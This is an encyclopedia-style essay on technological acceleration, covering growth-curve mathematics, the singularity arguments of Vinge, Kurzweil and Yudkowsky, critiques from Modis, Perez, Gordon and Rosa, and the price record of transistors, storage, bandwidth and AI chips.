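# Lasting technological acceleration and the singularity thesis of Vinge and Kurzweil

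## What it means for technology to accelerate

Technological acceleration is the idea that technology changes faster as time goes on. Writers have drawn two conclusions from it. The first is that fast change is now permanent, because progress in computers and the networks that connect them compounds every year. On this view, there will be no period of calm like those that followed the railways and electricity. The second, more far-reaching conclusion is that the acceleration leads to a technological singularity, a break after which human affairs cannot go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, argued for this in 1993, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil has argued for a version of it since 1999.

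But "faster" can mean several things, and an argument that works for one meaning may fail for another. The differences are easiest to see by comparing growth curves.

### Five kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period: X(t) = a + bt. A library that buys 1,000 books a year grows this way. Its doubling time increases as it grows. Going from 10,000 books to 20,000 takes ten years, the next doubling takes twenty, and the one after that takes forty.

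In exponential growth, a quantity increases in proportion to its current size. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year. The formula is X(t) = X₀ · 2^(t/D), where X₀ is the starting amount and D is the constant doubling time. The doubling time is about 70 years at 1% a year and ten years at 7.2%.

Exponential growth accelerates in absolute amounts but not in percentage terms. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years adds 1 in the first decade, 2 in the second and 512 in the tenth, but it grows by exactly 100% in each. Dividing each value by the one before shows whether growth is exponential. The resulting factors are constant if it is, and they rise if growth is faster. MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* applies this test to the square numbers. For 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 the factors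 fall from 4 to 2.25, 1.78, 1.56 and 1.44, so the squares grow more slowly than an exponential. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same number, an exponential is a straight line and anything faster bends upwards.

Logistic growth starts out like exponential growth but levels off at a ceiling. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) writes it as X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is the growing quantity, X′ its speed of growth, K the ceiling and r a constant. While X is tiny compared with K, the bracket hardly changes and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and so does the speed of growth. The chart looks like a stretched S, so it is commonly called an S-curve. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and once X has passed half of K it cannot double again.

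In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. Take X(t) = 2^(2^(t/10)), with t in years. It starts at 2 and reaches 4 after ten years, 16 after twenty, 256 after thirty and 65,536 after forty, so it doubles once in the first decade, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. Kurzweil says computing grows this way. The values soon become enormous, but they remain finite at every date.

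In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the quantity itself. The simplest formula is X(t) = c/(t_c − t), where c is a constant and t_c is a fixed date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and at t_c the formula divides by zero.

Sandberg gives an equation that describes most of these cases, X′ = gX^φ, where g is a constant. Growth is linear if φ is 0, exponential if it is 1, and follows the hyperbola just described if it is 2. Any value above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. As Johansen and Sornette (2001) note in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the growth rate need only rise with some positive power of the quantity, however small. If φ is 1.1, for example, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes ten years, the infinite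 series of doublings ends after about 149 years.

Double exponential growth is faster than growth at φ = 1 but eventually slower than growth at any higher φ. Sandberg's example is a quantity X that starts at 1 and grows at the rate X(1 + log X). It grows double exponentially and is finite at all times. If the logarithm is squared, so that the rate is X(1 + (log X)²), X becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. Historical data on technology are unlikely to be good enough to distinguish two rules this similar, so anyone who favours one over the other needs a reason from outside the data.

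Johansen and Sornette also show how the logistic equation can produce hyperbolic growth if its ceiling, K, can rise. A larger population, X, invents more, and inventions such as farming and vaccines let the Earth support more people, so K rises with X. If K rises fast enough, the braking term becomes negligible and growth becomes hyperbolic. The same equation can therefore lead to a plateau or an explosion, depending on whether growth raises its own ceiling, and much of the dispute over technology is about whether it does.

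### A worked example

Let quantity A double every ten years, starting from 1. Let quantity B follow 100/(100 − t), which also starts from 1.

| Year | A (exponential) | B (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 32 | 2 |
| 90 | 512 | 10 |
| 99.9 | about 1,017 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,024 | no value |

B grows slowly for most of the century, taking fifty years to double once. At year 50 it is growing by 2% a year, and a forecaster who extended that rate would expect B to reach about 5.4 in year 100. But B's growth rate is 1/(100 − t), which keeps rising and overtakes A's in about year 86. B itself passes A only about five weeks before year 100. At year 100 B has no value, because calculating it would require dividing 100 by zero. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, or a finite-time singularity when it falls at a definite date.

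The date depends on B's starting value. If B had started at 2 under the same growth rule, it would have become infinite at year 50.

Nobody has to believe that a real quantity ever becomes infinite. Some growth theorists whom Sandberg quotes discard every equation with φ above 1, because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg finds this too strict, since it requires a rough model to hold for all time, and a formula that eventually fails may still describe the present and the near future well. The equations of gravity also have singularities, which physicists take as marking the limits of the theory. Johansen and Sornette similarly read a singularity in a growth curve as an idealisation that signals a change of regime, like the point at which water boils. This seems right, but the result is weaker than it may sound. If B were a real quantity, the formula would imply that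 its growth could not continue on the same terms past year 100, but not whether a boom, a slump or a gentle levelling-off would follow.

A singularity need not involve an infinite quantity either. Johansen and Sornette give the example of the function that solves p = exp(tp), which starts at 1 and reaches only about 2.72 at its critical time, when its growth rate becomes infinite. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, also explained his choice of word without requiring anything infinite. In mathematics, he noted, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and in physics it is a place where the rules change profoundly.

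### The "knee" of the curve

Popular accounts of exponential growth often mention a "knee", the point where a flat-looking curve suddenly shoots upwards. Kurzweil has written that beyond the knee growth becomes "explosive and profoundly transformative". The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) makes the obvious objection that exponential curves do not have knees.

A chart of quantity A over the hundred years that end at year 100 shows why. The line stays near the bottom until roughly year 70, when it reaches an eighth of its final height, and then rises steeply. A chart of the hundred years that end at year 50, with the vertical axis rescaled to fit, looks identical, except that the steep rise begins at year 20. Wherever the chart stops, the knee in the curve appears a little to the left of the edge, so people at any date will think it has only just happened.

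A more formal definition of the knee does not help. If the knee is the point where the line bends most sharply, then for any exponential it falls where the slope is about 0.71. For A, that is near year 34. But if A is counted in thousands instead of units, the sharpest bend moves to about year 133, even though A itself is the same.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil largely concedes that an exponential curve has no distinct knee, but defends the idea of a knee by pointing to the consequences of growth. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two stretches of curve look the same, he writes, but the consequences of the later one were far greater. This is a fair reply, but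 it makes the knee depend on some threshold, such as the number of connected people at which commerce and politics change. One has to argue for that threshold from what networks do, since the growth rate doesn't determine where it lies.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

An S-curve does have a real bend, but it bends toward slower growth. Suppose quantity L follows an S-curve that starts out alongside A and has a ceiling of 1,000. At year 50, A is 32 and L is 31, a difference that a 3% measurement error would hide. By year 100, A has reached 1,024 and L only 506, and by year 150 they are at 32,768 and 970. If the ceiling were a million instead, L would be almost exactly 32 at year 50. The record up to year 50 therefore provides almost no evidence of whether there is a ceiling or how high it is.

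When an S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential exceeds it by a proportion p/(1 − p). The gap is 1% when the S-curve is at 1% of its ceiling, 15% when it is at 13%, and 100% when it is at half. Evidence of a ceiling therefore appears late, after much of the growth (counted in doublings) has already happened.

The forecaster Theodore Modis bases a general argument on this resemblance. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) holds that every exponential curve in a real growth process is part of an S-curve, and that growth begins to look explosive no later than about 13% of the way to the ceiling. In a later book chapter, *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he concludes that only about a tenfold increase remains after Kurzweil's knee.

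The premise that growth must eventually flatten is plausible for any single process on a finite planet. The factor of ten is much shakier, because it assumes that the S-curve and the exponential are starting to diverge now, which early data cannot establish. If the ceiling is a thousand times higher than Modis supposes, there is room for ten more doublings. Showing that growth must flatten some day does not show that it is about to, and only the second claim is much use for predicting the next fifty years.

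### What people mean by "singularity"

The first known use of the word "singularity" for technology comes from Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. Von Neumann was a mathematician and one of the designers of the modern computer. In *John von Neumann*, written for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. He writes that these trends seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could no longer go on in its familiar form.

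The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words. Ulam put quotation marks around the sentence just before it, about the interests of humanity changing, but not around this one. He gives no date for the conversation, and his wording leaves open which of the two men chose the term. When he sent the first draft to Robert Oppenheimer at the Institute for Advanced Study, Ulam (1957) apologised for having written it in haste to meet a deadline. It would therefore be unwise to base a theory on the exact phrase, or to suppose that either man had a formula like B's in mind.

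Since then the word has taken on too many meanings. Sandberg counts nine and finds several of them mixed together in Vinge's 1993 essay. One is nearly the reverse of the popular idea, because it defines the singularity as the midpoint of an S-curve, where change is fastest and starts to slow down. Most of the discussion, however, concerns three meanings that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished.

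According to the view called Accelerating Change, technology feeds on itself, so people who expect the future to bring as much change as the recent past will expect too little. In its strong form, the view is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so we can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive. Kurzweil is its leading advocate.

The Event Horizon is a claim about knowledge. Once technology produces minds smarter than human ones, the future becomes stranger than other technology alone could make it, and on the strong version it becomes wholly unpredictable. Yudkowsky points out that to predict where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. He credits this meaning of "singularity" to Vinge, and Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, did summarize his position in two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible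 result of a few more years of progress, and the progress that follows it would be harder to understand than any in the past. In the same debate, he treated "Verticality", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's label for near-vertical growth, as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Yudkowsky also credits Vinge with coining the word "singularity", but Ulam's memoir, which Vinge cites in his 2005 talk, is decades older.

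The remaining meaning is the Intelligence Explosion, an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can in turn produce greater intelligence, each improvement helps to bring about the next. In the strong version, this process is like a nuclear chain reaction, in which every step sets off more than one further step of similar size.

Yudkowsky's main observation is that the modest versions of the three views support one another, but the strong versions contradict one another. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, is making a detailed forecast of a period that cannot be forecast, according to the Event Horizon view. That person also assumes that those machines will not speed up the trend, which contradicts the Intelligence Explosion view.

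The three also differ in the growth curves they require. Accelerating Change requires nothing faster than exponential growth. The Event Horizon requires no particular curve, since slow and steady progress could eventually produce a single machine of superhuman ability. The comparison with fission makes the Intelligence Explosion seem simpler than it is. If each step triggers the same number of further steps and takes the same time, growth is exponential, perhaps with a very short doubling time. Growth is hyperbolic only if the steps also become quicker as intelligence rises.

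People often conflate whether the acceleration lasts with whether it leads to a break. A technology could double every ten years for centuries without ever causing a break. Technology could also follow an S-curve, with a ceiling not far off, and still produce a machine that outthinks its makers before progress levels out.

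## The claim that change will no longer settle down

The clearest version of the argument for lasting acceleration comes from management consulting. In 2009 the consultancy Deloitte first published its Shift Index, which Wladawsky-Berger (2012) describes as an attempt to measure the long-term effects of the digital revolution with 25 metrics. John Hagel and John Seely Brown, co-chairmen of the firm's Center for the Edge, led the project. They and their colleagues set out the argument in the 2013 edition, in Deloitte's *From exponential technologies to exponential innovation*. It has three premises:

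1. Electricity, the telephone and the internal combustion engine each brought a sharp burst of innovation and then stabilized. Clear winners emerged and stayed at or near the top for decades.
2. The cost-performance of computing power, data storage and bandwidth has improved exponentially, faster than that of electricity or telephones, and shows no sign of stabilizing.
3. People build new products on these technologies, and the new products become platforms for others, so innovations keep coming.

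Hagel and colleagues conclude that the old pattern of upheaval followed by calm "no longer exists".

The Center's stated purpose is to help senior executives profit from emerging opportunities, and a firm that sells advice on disruption stands to gain if its clients expect disruption to continue. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine the report's cases. Almost all of them, including Tesla, Uber and the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa, come from industries that were in upheaval at the time.

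### Did earlier technologies settle?

The first premise is only partly true. In US government statistics, the average household price of electricity, unadjusted for inflation, fell from about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to about 2 cents around 1970. This decline lasted nearly seventy years, longer than "sharp burst" suggests. Someone looking at the figures in 1940 could have written that electricity showed no sign of stabilizing.

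The part about clear winners holds up better. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler dominated the American car market from the 1920s until long after the Second World War. However, digital industries have produced lasting winners too. Hagel and colleagues cited the app-based car services Uber, Lyft, Sidecar and Instacar as an example of accelerating disruption. Sidecar closed at the end of 2015, and Uber and Lyft have led the American market ever since. According to The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone were to spend $750 billion on data centres in 2025 and 2026. All four were already giants in 2013. Parts of the digital economy have already settled down, if that means the same few companies stay on top.

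### From cheap computing to constant innovation

The second premise fairly described the data in 2013, since the price of a million transistors had fallen from $222 in 1992 to six cents in 2012. It is harder to conclude from this that rapid change is permanent. Hagel and colleagues say they see no slowdown "at least in the foreseeable future", and they discuss three-dimensional chips as a replacement if progress in ordinary chips flattens out. Their claim therefore requires a successor to be ready each time a technology stops improving, but we can't infer from past price falls that the next successor will arrive.

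The third premise is the weakest, and the best evidence against it comes from the Deloitte report itself. Between 1999 and 2011, the combined cost-performance of computing, storage and bandwidth grew by 49% a year, while American labour productivity grew by 2% a year. Over twelve years, that makes the core technologies about 120 times better and an hour of work about 27% more productive. The report's "topple rate", which measures how quickly companies in a sector change places at the top, had risen by 39% since the advent of the microchip. If that took forty years, the average increase was about 0.8% a year. Exponential progress in these technologies evidently does not produce comparable progress in what people do with them.

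Hagel and colleagues argue that the productivity gap exists because people and organizations have not yet learned to use what the technology offers, and that large gains are still to come. They may be right, because American factories also took decades to reorganize around electric motors. But if so, computing is following the same path as electricity, which fits poorly with their argument that the old pattern is over.

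### Perez's surges

The report cites Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan scholar of technology and economic development, as its source for the old pattern. Perez does not think the pattern has ended.

In her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, Carlota Perez defined a technological revolution as a cluster of closely related technologies, products and industries that can transform the whole economy. It usually includes a cheap input that every industry uses, such as oil or microchips, and a new infrastructure. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, Lebdioui (2025) asked her how green technology compares with past revolutions. She answered that it is not a technological revolution, because its parts do not reinforce one another. Expertise in solar power does not make someone an expert in wind, whereas skills in electronics, software and the internet build on each other.

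Perez divides the "great surge of development" that each revolution sets off into two main periods, installation and deployment, separated by a turning point. During installation, financiers pay for experiments with the new technology, new industries destroy old ones, inequality grows, and speculation ends in one or more crashes. The turning point is a time of recession or weak, uneven growth, when people who have lost their livelihoods often turn to populist leaders. If governments respond by rebuilding institutions, deployment follows. In this period, which Perez calls a golden age, the technology spreads through society and many more people benefit.

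It ends because the industries of a revolution mature at about the same time. They run out of ways to raise productivity or find new customers, profits come under pressure, and the search for something radically new begins. Perez's (2025) lecture slides, *The world is at a crossroads*, illustrate the end of the mass-production age with electric can openers and electric carving knives, sold into saturated markets.

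| Revolution | Begins | Boom during installation | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine manufacturing and canals | 1770s | Canal mania | "Great British Leap" |
| Coal, steam, iron and railways | 1830s | Railway mania | Victorian boom |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1870s | Gilded Age | Belle Époque and Progressive Era |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1910s | Roaring Twenties | Post-war boom |
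| Information and communications | 1970s | Dot-com boom and "global casino" | Possibly still to come |

The calm in this scheme is only relative. Cars, plastics and household appliances spread through the rich countries during the post-war boom, so daily life changed a great deal, but the direction of change had settled. Perez also expects upheaval to keep returning, since another revolution eventually follows. She disagrees with Hagel and colleagues about whether there will be a settled period between upheavals.

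Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, argues that AI is a revolutionary technology but does not start a technological revolution of its own. It depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors, so it belongs to the revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s. It may become that revolution's third leap, after computers and the internet, and may also prepare the ground for a sixth revolution based on biotechnology and new materials. She compares it to plastics, which entered almost every industry in the middle of the mass-production age without starting a new one. In 2025 she told Lebdioui that AI was the "latest addition" to information technology. She also told a Financial Times columnist, whose article appeared in The Irish Times, that she had "not seen a golden age happening without a crash".

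The timing is a problem for Perez. According to the page for her current research project, *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, a surge usually lasts 50 to 60 years, but this one "has lasted much longer". Counting from 1971, it should be close to exhaustion, yet Perez places the world at the turning point, with the golden age still ahead. Her comparison of AI with plastics has a similar problem. Plastics arrived about twenty years after Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913, and Bessemer steel, another of her examples, about thirty years after the railway age began. The AI boom came some fifty years after the microprocessor. A defender of lasting acceleration could argue that new leaps after half a century are what we should expect if the old pattern is ending.

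Perez can reply that politics has delayed the golden age. She argues that governments met the crashes of 2000 and 2008 with cheap money when they should have reformed finance. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a settled period would count in its favour while the absence of one could be blamed on governments. The historical record is of little help, since only four surges have been completed and their dating is inconsistent. In the interview, Perez dates the Belle Époque golden age from 1871 but places the turning point that should precede it in the recession of the 1890s. Nuvolari's *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, a reappraisal of the wider literature on long waves of growth, accepts that the approach has provided useful insights but proposes to analyse the same history in terms of "development blocks".

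Many economists now doubt that AI will fit the earlier pattern. According to IBTimes UK's *'AI May Give Us Only a Few Years'*, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and technology leaders, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement in July 2026 warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. One of the organizers, Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at the AI company Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt. The statement warns about what may happen over the next ten years, so it is not yet evidence against Perez. But if the signatories are right, her comparison with plastics will prove badly wrong.

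### Was change faster a century ago?

Hagel and colleagues also call the current pace of technological advance "unprecedented in history". The American economist Robert Gordon has made the best-known case that it isn't, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016).

Gordon compares how Americans lived at different dates. In 1870 most households carried water in and waste out, lit their rooms with candles or oil lamps, cooked and heated with wood or coal, and travelled no faster than a horse unless they took a train. By 1940 about four in five homes had electric light and seven in ten had running water. Someone from 1870 would have found an ordinary city apartment of 1940 astonishing. Cars had replaced horses, and the telephone, radio and cinema were familiar. Life expectancy at birth rose from 47 years in 1900 to about 63 in 1940.

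The decades after 1970 look much less dramatic by this test. A house of 1970 already had the plumbing, wiring, refrigerator, washing machine and television of a house today, though in worse versions. Jet airliners entered regular service in the 1950s, and passengers today fly no faster. Gordon accepts that entertainment, communication and information technology kept changing quickly, but he argues that they make up only part of life, while the earlier inventions transformed food, housing, health, transport and work within a couple of generations.

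Gordon finds a similar pattern in the growth of total factor productivity, which is the growth in output left over after accounting for increases in labour and capital. Economists often use it as a rough measure of technical progress. It averaged about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.6% from 1970 to 1994. It rose to 1.0% in the decade to 2004, as businesses adopted the internet, and then fell to 0.4% in the decade to 2014.

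Critics often object that economic statistics miss much of the value of digital services, because many are free. Gordon replies that the statistics missed even more in the past, since they barely counted the value of clean water or lower child mortality. He has also asked readers to choose between giving up every invention since 2002 and giving up running water and indoor toilets. This choice is a poor measure of the speed of change, because it compares ten years of inventions with a system that took generations to build.

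Gordon's comparison seriously weakens the claim that the current pace of change is unprecedented. It also helps to explain the productivity gap in the Deloitte report, since computing can improve very quickly while most of what people eat, wear and live in changes slowly. It is weaker evidence against the claim that change will never settle down, because technology could change more slowly than it did between 1870 and 1940 and still keep changing indefinitely. Gordon's figures also stop in 2014, years before the current AI boom.

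### A society that has to keep accelerating

Long before the Shift Index, the American writer Alvin Toffler argued in *Future Shock* (1970) that people can adapt to only so much change at once, and that constant change had already pushed many in the rich countries past their limit. He compared their condition to culture shock, but without the traveller's option of going home, because their own society had changed.

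There may be a limit to how much change people can absorb, as Toffler argued, but he did not show where it lies. He relied partly on research in which psychiatrists gave points to events such as a divorce, a new job or a house move, and found that people with high scores fell ill slightly more often. In a 1970 study of about 2,500 American sailors, the correlation between score and later illness was about 0.12, so differences in life changes accounted for between 1% and 2% of the differences in illness. Most of the events on the list had little to do with technology. Half a century later, people have taken up personal computers, the internet and smartphones without the general breakdown that Toffler feared.

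The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa asks why societies keep accelerating when so many of their members feel short of time. In *Social Acceleration*, published in German in 2005 and in English in 2013, he distinguishes three kinds of acceleration.

Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production. Social change accelerates when jobs, family arrangements, fashions and institutions stay the same for shorter periods, so that past experience becomes a worse guide to the future. A son might once have inherited his father's trade. Later, people chose their own trade and kept it for life, and now many change occupation several times. The pace of life accelerates when people fit more actions and experiences into each day by hurrying, cutting out breaks or doing several things at once.

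Rosa argues that the pace of life speeds up even though faster technology saves time, because the amount people do grows faster than the time they save. If an email takes half as long to write as a letter but people write four times as many, they spend twice as long on correspondence. He also argues that the three kinds of acceleration form a circle. People who are short of time want faster technology, which changes how they work and live, and they must hurry to keep up with the changes.

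In later work Rosa added the idea of dynamic stabilization. A modern society, he argues, must grow, speed up and innovate just to preserve its existing structure. For example, if output per hour rises by 2% a year and total output stays the same, after ten years the economy needs about 18% fewer hours of work. Unless people share out the remaining work, some lose their jobs, tax revenue falls, and governments struggle to pay for the pensions and health care on which their public support depends. Growth prevents this, but the economy must then grow again the next year from a higher level.

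Rosa thinks this way of keeping society stable undermines itself, because acceleration wears out the nature, politics and people it depends on. They cannot all speed up to the same degree. Forests and fish stocks regrow at their own pace, and the atmosphere absorbs carbon dioxide more slowly than industry emits it. Democracies need time to debate and reach agreement, so markets and technologies change faster than the laws meant to govern them. Rosa treats burnout and depression as signs that individuals cannot keep up either. He also describes a frenetic standstill, in which everything keeps changing but nobody feels they are going anywhere.

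Some evidence contradicts parts of this argument. The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that Americans gained several hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003. Rosa can answer that people may feel rushed even when they have more free time, but that claim needs its own evidence. Japan is harder to reconcile with dynamic stabilization. Its economy, measured in current prices, was no larger in 2012 than in the mid-1990s, yet its elections, pensions and hospitals kept working and unemployment stayed low by international standards. The test is imperfect, because Japanese companies never stopped innovating and the government borrowed heavily, to more than twice the country's annual output. Still, Japan's experience suggests that a rich society can go without much growth for longer than Rosa's argument implies.

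### Three meanings of "permanent"

Rosa and Hagel and colleagues describe acceleration as lasting, but they mean different things by it. "Permanent" can be read in at least three ways, and different evidence would refute each.

The most cautious version of the claim is that no plateau is in sight. It describes current trends, and a sustained slowdown would refute it. The signs of such a slowdown would be several years of lengthening doubling times in computing, storage and bandwidth, with no successor technology taking over, and less turnover among leading products and companies. The Shift Index supports permanence only in this sense, which is a weak one, as the example of electricity in 1940 shows.

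Rosa argues that modern societies structurally require acceleration. A country would refute him if it went a generation without growing, speeding up or innovating and still kept its jobs, public services and elections intact. A slowdown alone would not, because a society can fail to get what it needs. If technology stalled and institutions then collapsed, Rosa would be right that societies need acceleration, even though it had not lasted.

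The boldest form of the claim is that rapid change will never end. Hagel and colleagues come close to this when they declare the old pattern over, but they claim much less because they speak only of the foreseeable future. No record of past growth, however long, could confirm the boldest claim. A single settled period across the whole economy, such as the golden age Perez hopes for, would refute it, and so would proof that technology in general has a limit. A physical limit on one kind of chip would not be enough, because engineers might switch to another kind.

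## The record in computation and connectivity

The argument that change will no longer settle down rests on three American price series that Deloitte published in its 2013 Shift Index report. Between 1992 and 2012, the price of a million transistors fell from $222 to six cents, and the price of a gigabyte of data storage fell from $569 to three cents. The price of 1,000 megabits per second of internet bandwidth fell from $1,245 in 1999 to $23 in 2012.

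The three declines are easier to compare as halving times. A fall from $222 to six cents is a factor of 3,700, or 11.9 halvings in twenty years, which is one every 1.7 years. The same calculation gives 1.4 years for storage and 2.3 years for bandwidth. These are averages between two end points, so they don't show whether the decline was steady.

All three series stop in 2012. If prices had kept falling at the same rates, by 2026 a million transistors would cost about 0.02 cents, 1,000 Mbps of bandwidth about 31 cents, and a terabyte of storage three cents. A terabyte actually cost about $15 in 2024.

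### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he lengthened the expected doubling time to two years. Moore's law strictly concerns only the number of components, but people often also use the name for falling prices and rising speeds.

The doubling came from shrinking the transistors. Each new generation of manufacturing reduced the smallest features on a chip to about 0.7 of their previous width. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, each transistor needed about half the area, and twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon.

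Smaller transistors were also faster, for a reason that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. Suppose engineers reduce a transistor's voltage and every dimension to 0.7 of their old values. Its capacitance, the charge it moves per volt when it switches, also falls to 0.7, and it can switch about 1.4 times as often. The power it uses is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half, of its old value. Its area also halves, so a square millimetre of chip can hold twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, without getting hotter. According to the Wikipedia article *Moore's law*, the energy efficiency of chips roughly doubled every 18 months under Dennard scaling, and vacuum tubes had earlier improved at a similar rate.

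Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could not keep lowering the supply voltage. A transistor is a switch, and some current leaks through it even when it is off. If the supply voltage falls, the voltage at which the transistor turns on must fall too, and each reduction of about a tenth of a volt in that turn-on voltage increases the leakage roughly tenfold. The supply voltage therefore stayed near one volt. With the voltage fixed, the calculation becomes 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, so a smaller transistor uses as much power as its predecessor in half the space, and the heat per square millimetre doubles.

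Chip makers responded by holding down clock speeds. Intel's fastest processor ran at 25 megahertz in 1989 and 3,800 in 2004, a 150-fold increase in fifteen years. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop processor reached 6,200 megahertz, an increase of about 60%. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on each chip, but these help only when software can divide a task into parts that run at the same time. Moore's law continued after Dennard scaling ended, so transistor counts kept rising long after individual programs stopped speeding up automatically.

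### The cost of a transistor since 2012

A new generation of chip technology makes transistors cheaper only if their density rises faster than the cost of processing a wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips. If density doubles and processing a wafer costs 40% more, each transistor costs 30% less. If the processing cost also doubles, the cost per transistor stays the same.

There is fairly good evidence that most of the saving did disappear, starting with the 28-nanometre generation. Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued this in 2014. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google told an industry conference that the 0.7 scaling had stalled at 28 nanometres and that costs had stayed flat from one generation to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* adds that, on Shah's figures, the cost of 100 million logic gates has risen since 2012, when the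 Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production at 28 nanometres. The Shift Index series for transistors also ends in 2012.

Or-Bach has a commercial interest in the finding, because his company develops an alternative to shrinking transistors. The finding is also hard for outsiders to check, because manufacturers guard their wafer costs closely. According to Cadence, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM pointed out in a conference keynote that all the graphs of rising transistor costs came from a single report, which was based on a model.

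Prices are easier to observe than costs. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm found that prices had been falling more slowly for memory chips, chips that contract manufacturers make to order, and Intel's processors. For Intel, he built a new price index from list prices and retail transactions and adjusted it for each chip's characteristics, so that a better processor at the same price counted as a price cut.

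The launch prices of Nvidia's graphics cards provide another rough check. The GTX 680 of 2012, an early 28-nanometre product, cost $499 and had 3.5 billion transistors, or about 14 cents per million. The RTX 4090 of 2022 cost 2.1 cents per million, and the RTX 5090 of 2025 cost 2.2 cents. The buyer's price per transistor therefore halved about every four years for a decade and then stopped falling. These prices don't measure manufacturing cost, because a card also contains memory and a cooler, and Nvidia's profit margins change. They do suggest that "flat since 2012" is too strong a description of what customers pay, although the old halving time of 1.7 years no longer holds.

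Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, a consultancy's analysis for investors, estimates that cost per transistor has begun to rise at N2 and A16, TSMC's latest processes. If so, each new generation now has to justify its cost through the value of the work customers do with it.

### What a dollar of computation buys

Cheaper transistors are only one way to get more computation for a dollar. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) compared the cost of standard calculations done by clerks with pencil and paper, mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and microchips. He found that performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the measure.

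Nearly all of the improvement came after the Second World War began. In a 2001 version of the study, Nordhaus estimated that the gain in the century before the war was perhaps tenfold, and that growth from 1940 to 2001 was 55% a year, or a doubling every 1.6 years. Growth continued as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced single transistors, which supports the idea that progress can continue after a particular technology is exhausted. The record also shows that the rate can change abruptly, since extending the trend of 1840–1940 would not have predicted the computer age.

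The best data for recent years cover AI chips. The research group Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, so it doubled every 1.7 years. Transistor prices fell at the same rate before 2012. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well. It therefore delivers 37 times the performance per dollar, which is also one doubling every 1.7 years.

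These gains are possible even with stagnant transistor costs because designers now use transistors differently. An AI chip devotes much of its area to multiplying large grids of numbers. This multiplication is most of the work in training a neural network, and it divides easily among thousands of small units. The improvement therefore applies to work of this kind and does little for someone editing documents on a laptop.

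The series also covers only three years, and its growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year, as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's 90% range for the annual growth rate is 36% to 66%. The calculation uses peak performance from specification sheets, which real workloads rarely reach. It also depends on profit margins, so a price cut by Nvidia would raise the series without any technical progress. Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average chip, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

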